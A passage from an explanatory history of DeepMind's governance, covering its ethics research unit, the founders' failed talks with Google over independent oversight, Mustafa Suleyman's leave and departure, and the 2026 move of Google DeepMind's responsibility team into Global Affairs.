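The unit began with about eight staff and planned to grow to about 25. Six unpaid outside fellows advised it: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey, who later joined Google. They were better known than the health reviewers but had a much smaller job, since they only gave advice and had no duty to inspect DeepMind or report on it.

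The unit's five principles committed it to social benefit, rigorous evidence, openness, a mix of disciplines and collaboration with the public. The openness principle had the most practical content. DeepMind promised to disclose whom it funded, attach no restrictions to its research grants and never try to influence the results. These promises protected outside researchers from pressure, much as the Partnership on AI tried to protect its staff, but did not give them any information about DeepMind that the company preferred to keep private.

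Suleyman's role in the ethics research unit is less clear than his role in the health panel. The unit was part of the policy and ethics work he led, Harding worked with him on policy, and its concerns were close to those of his lectures and essays. But Harding and Legassick ran the unit and signed its launch post, which does not mention him. He was most likely its sponsor within the company, though there is no good evidence that he directed its research.

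By the end of 2019 the ethics research unit had produced a modest amount of work. In 2019 Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, both of DeepMind, published a paper on fairness in machine learning. They used diagrams of cause and effect to separate the ways a trait such as sex can influence a decision, so that a designer could block only the unfair ones. DeepMind also worked with the RSA on a citizens' jury, in which members of the public heard evidence about automated decisions and debated when organisations should use them. The RSA turned the lessons into a guide in 2019.

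The jury was the closest DeepMind came to the public decision-making that Suleyman called for in Wired. But the jurors gave their views on AI in general, and DeepMind did not have to change anything in response.

No one has shown that the unit could stop or change a DeepMind product, either. Legassick and Harding described research, funding and advice, but mentioned no right to review a project before launch. Staff may have influenced colleagues informally, and colleagues can sometimes have more influence than a distant committee, but DeepMind is not known to have altered or dropped any product because of the unit.

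DeepMind does not seem to have announced an end to the ethics research unit. The name gradually fell out of use after Suleyman left in 2019, and Harding later moved to the University of Cambridge. It is unclear whether the unit ever reached 25 people. Its line of research continued and became more influential, whereas the health panel's inspections did not continue after the panel ended. In 2021, Isaac and Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, were among those who published a widely used survey of the risks of language models.

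### The responsibility team in 2026

By 2026 the company, now called Google DeepMind, had a much larger group working on the risks of its own products, an AI responsibility team of about 90 people. The team tested Google's models for dangers such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users. It worked much more closely on products than Ethics and Society had.

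In late August 2026, reports emerged that Google was moving the team out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September, as part of the wider reorganisation described in DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive earlier in August, after delays to its models and a run of senior departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

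Several members of the team feared losing independence and access to the people building the models, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report based on Quartz's coverage. Both fears are reasonable. Testers need to see a model early, while developers can still change it, and a division that lobbies governments has an interest in how bad results are perceived. But a team outside the lab does not answer to the managers who want to release the model, which could make it freer to object.

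Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over its models and products. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind. She also said publishing research externally would remain important. These are current managers' promises about what a parent company will keep allowing, and the health panel had asked in 2018 what would make such promises last.

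## The talks with Google over control of DeepMind, and Suleyman's exit in 2019

Since before Google bought DeepMind, Suleyman had been looking for a way to make such promises last. After the sale, he and Hassabis spent years trying to change the terms of Google's ownership.

The fullest account of these talks is Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which draws on interviews with both men. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby therefore knows a lot about what the founders wanted, and probably less about how Google saw the talks. Hal Hodson in 2019 and Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal in 2021 had already reported parts of the story, both relying heavily on anonymous sources.

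### The ethics and safety board

The founders' first attempt was the ethics and safety board they made a condition of the 2014 sale. In a 2022 interview published in Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman recalled that Google already thought they were "pretty nuts" to be working on AGI, and thought the same about their wanting a board to manage the long-term consequences of superintelligence.

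The condition was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. Senior barristers in London drew it up. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever built any, and was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Hodson's source believed the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source said all three founders sat on the board.

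DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement. The agreement may well have existed, but it was probably less useful than it sounds. AGI was still hypothetical, so a right to control it gave DeepMind little say over what Google did with less advanced systems in the meantime. The board also included all three founders, so it was not independent of DeepMind. The founders spent the next few years asking for control, which suggests they had not secured it in 2014.

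Suleyman promised in June 2015 to make the board members' names public, but they were still secret when Hodson wrote in 2019. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Mallaby reports that the meeting produced no agreement. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival lab.

Press reports at the time dated the board's first meeting to early 2016, probably because Hassabis told journalists that January, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." He may have been referring to the meeting at SpaceX five months earlier, in which case "very well" overstated the board's progress.

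### The proposals of 2015–2018

The founders also wanted a new board for DeepMind itself. This 3-3-3 board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet owned the whole company but would have held only a third of the votes. When the two sides disagreed, either would have needed two of the independents for a majority.

In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that normally does not bind either side. The deal included a board that could outvote Google. Google raised objections that November, and the deal went no further.

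The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a friend of Suleyman's, pledged $1 billion. The money would have weakened Google's simplest argument, that it funded DeepMind. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019. At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have lasted between seven and eight years, and Hoffman's share about 18 months. DeepMind would also have needed new customers if it fell out with Google, since Suleyman's division sold only to Google and its sister companies.

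Google did not have to sell DeepMind, however much the founders raised. The money was probably most useful as a threat, because it would have let the founders leave and take colleagues with them. Hodson found that many employees felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would not have wanted them to join a competitor. But the founders had a financial reason to stay, since part of their payment for the original sale to Google depended on it. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed that payment back by two years.

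In June 2017 the founders showed staff a more ambitious plan, in which DeepMind would become a global interest company that issued no shares and paid no dividends. British law already allows companies without shareholders, and many charities and clubs use that form. Nobody can take over such a company by buying its shares, and its directors do not have to earn a return for an owner. According to Olson's reporting, as summarised in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), the founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

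Google replied that this made no sense when it had put so much money into DeepMind. The objection was reasonable, because Alphabet's directors answer to shareholders, who would have wanted to know why the company was giving up a research lab it had bought for hundreds of millions and was still funding.

In 2018 the two sides discussed a smaller change, splitting DeepMind's research from its applied work. This looks easier to agree on, since Google wanted products and Hassabis cared most about research. It would also have separated Hassabis's main work from Suleyman's. The plan collapsed that April. One likely difficulty was that Google's future products depended on the research, so giving it up would have meant losing most of the value. Part of the split happened later, on Google's terms, when the health team moved to Google.

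In spring 2019 Google appointed its own external council to consider issues such as facial recognition. It closed the council little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of the members. In an update to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google wrote that it was "going back to the drawing board".

Olson reported that the talks ended much later than April 2018, with DeepMind telling its staff in April 2021 that they were over. Both dates can be right if the last detailed plan failed in 2018 and the two sides kept talking for three more years. Suleyman had left DeepMind well before April 2021. After the talks ended, Olson reported, DeepMind's work would be overseen by the Advanced Technology Review Council, an ethics board inside Google made up mostly of senior Google executives. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different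 structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

### Were the talks futile?

Mallaby reports that both founders later judged the talks futile. Hassabis came to believe that being able to influence decisions in person mattered more than a formal structure.

They are right about the result. Google accepted none of the proposals, and DeepMind ended up under a committee of its owner's executives. It is less clear that the talks had to fail. The founders' best chance came in 2013, when they were negotiating the sale and, according to Hodson, had enough cash not to need it. After the sale, they were asking an owner to give up control and had little to offer in return.

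In August 2026, Google agreed to invest in Discovery Loop, a new company started by its departing chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Dean said that it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. The investment suggests that timing mattered in the DeepMind talks. Google can evidently accept such terms when it knows about them before it invests, but giving up control of DeepMind, which it already owned, was a much bigger request.

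Hassabis preferred to have a say in decisions, but that same month he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis also became chief scientist of Alphabet and said that he wanted time for "the big picture", so he may still have a lot of influence over the largest decisions. Some of his staff doubted it, and one engineer told Fortune (2026) that colleagues wondered whether he would eventually leave altogether. Days later, several engineers told Fortune (2026) that they feared for the firewall between DeepMind and Google. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its autonomy in research.

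Even if Google is right, Hassabis keeps his seat only as long as Google wants him there, and he cannot pass it on. A 3-3-3 board would still have had three independent members after he stepped down.

But a board might not have helped much either. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days because staff and investors took his side. Under most of the founders' plans, DeepMind would have relied mainly on Google for money and computing power. Independent directors could have refused Google once or twice, and might have made it explain itself in public, but they would have struggled to defy it for long.

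In 2022, Suleyman was less harsh about the effort than "futile" suggests. He told Hoffman that they had made "a lot of mistakes", which he did not specify, in setting up the ethics and safety board. He said he could not call it a definite success, but that "radical experimentation" was still essential.

Several people told Hodson that Mike Bracken, a member of the health panel, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than oversight. They also said that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a non-executive director. DeepMind had "no recollection" of this. If it happened, Suleyman refused to give outsiders the kind of power over his own division that he wanted Google to give them over DeepMind.

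### The leave and the inquiry

On 21 August 2019 Bloomberg reported that Suleyman was on leave after "controversy over some of the projects he led" (Turner and Bergen, 2019, *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*). Turner and Bergen also described the trouble over patient records and wrote that he had lost the daily running of the health unit when Google took over the Streams team. A DeepMind spokeswoman said only that he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". The company called the decision mutual and expected him back by the end of the year, according to Digital Health's *Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’* (2019).

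Neither explanation was very informative, and others soon suggested their own. Sifted's *Alarm bells ring after Mustafa Suleyman placed on leave from AI lab* (2019) said the big question was whether the leave was a sign of a rift between Google and DeepMind.

In January 2021, the Wall Street Journal gave a different account, reporting that Suleyman had lost most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Google and DeepMind then confirmed that employees had raised concerns about his management style and that an external lawyer had helped investigate them. They said that, as a result, he had taken professional training and was "not managing large teams". They would not disclose the lawyer's conclusions, according to a CNBC report carried in The Standard's *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style*. An anonymous source told CNBC that some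 of the complaints had gone to a member of the health panel. Eileen Burbidge, a former panel member, welcomed the inquiry and Suleyman's apology, and said she was still "a big fan" of his.

In August 2021 Insider reported years of complaints about bullying and public humiliation, and at least two incidents that had led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021). Olson wrote in a 2022 column that the outside law firm had found that Suleyman bullied staff, and that DeepMind removed him from management shortly afterwards. DeepMind declined to comment. The companies did not confirm the settlements or a finding of bullying in their statement.

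Suleyman told the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard", and he apologised "unequivocally" to those affected. A year later he told Hoffman, "I really screwed up." He said that his expectations had been unreasonable and had created "a very rough environment for some people", and that he had been working with a coach for several years. He also said that "a couple of colleagues" had complained in about 2017 and 2018, which sounds like fewer people and a shorter period than Insider reported. Hoffman was a friend and was announcing that he had hired Suleyman, so he had little reason to press him on the difference.

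The complaints are the best-supported explanation for the leave, because the companies confirmed the inquiry and linked it to his loss of management duties. Bloomberg's explanation fits the dates less well. By August 2019 the ruling on patient records was two years old, and Google had announced the health team's move nine months earlier. The disputes over his projects may have weakened his position, but nobody has shown that they caused the leave.

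There is even less evidence that Google wanted him out because of his views. He had pressed Google for years to give up control of DeepMind, and Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* reports that he was among those who resisted its AI work for the US Department of Defense. But Google then gave him a job in AI policy, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to silence him.

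### The policy post at Google

Suleyman's move to Google became public on 5 December 2019. Hassabis wrote that his co-founder had "helped set us up for long-term success", Sifted reported. Suleyman was to start in January, working on AI policy with Dean, who then led Google's AI research, and Kent Walker, its head of legal and global affairs. The news came days after Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their posts at Alphabet, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). DeepMind's remaining founders therefore lost both Suleyman and Page, their most important sympathiser at the top of the company, in the same week.

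Tech Brew called the new job a promotion. Suleyman became a vice-president at Google, with only two layers of management between him and Pichai, but he no longer ran his old division. In 2021, Google and DeepMind described the job as an "individual contributor role" in which he worked on AI policy and regulation.

He also sat for a time on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the internal Google committee that Olson later reported would oversee DeepMind. Suleyman had wanted outsiders to do this. He may already have been on the council by August 2019, when Turner and Bergen wrote that he served on a small internal group, probably the same council, that vetted particular projects. Google had formed that group after the uproar over its Pentagon contract.

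Little is publicly known about what he changed in Google's policies. His last title suggests that his work moved back towards products, and Hoffman said that Suleyman had also worked on large-scale models at Google.

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 to become a venture partner at Greylock, the investment firm where Hoffman was a partner. His job there was to invest in AI start-ups and advise young companies, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Exits Google for VC Firm Greylock* (2022).
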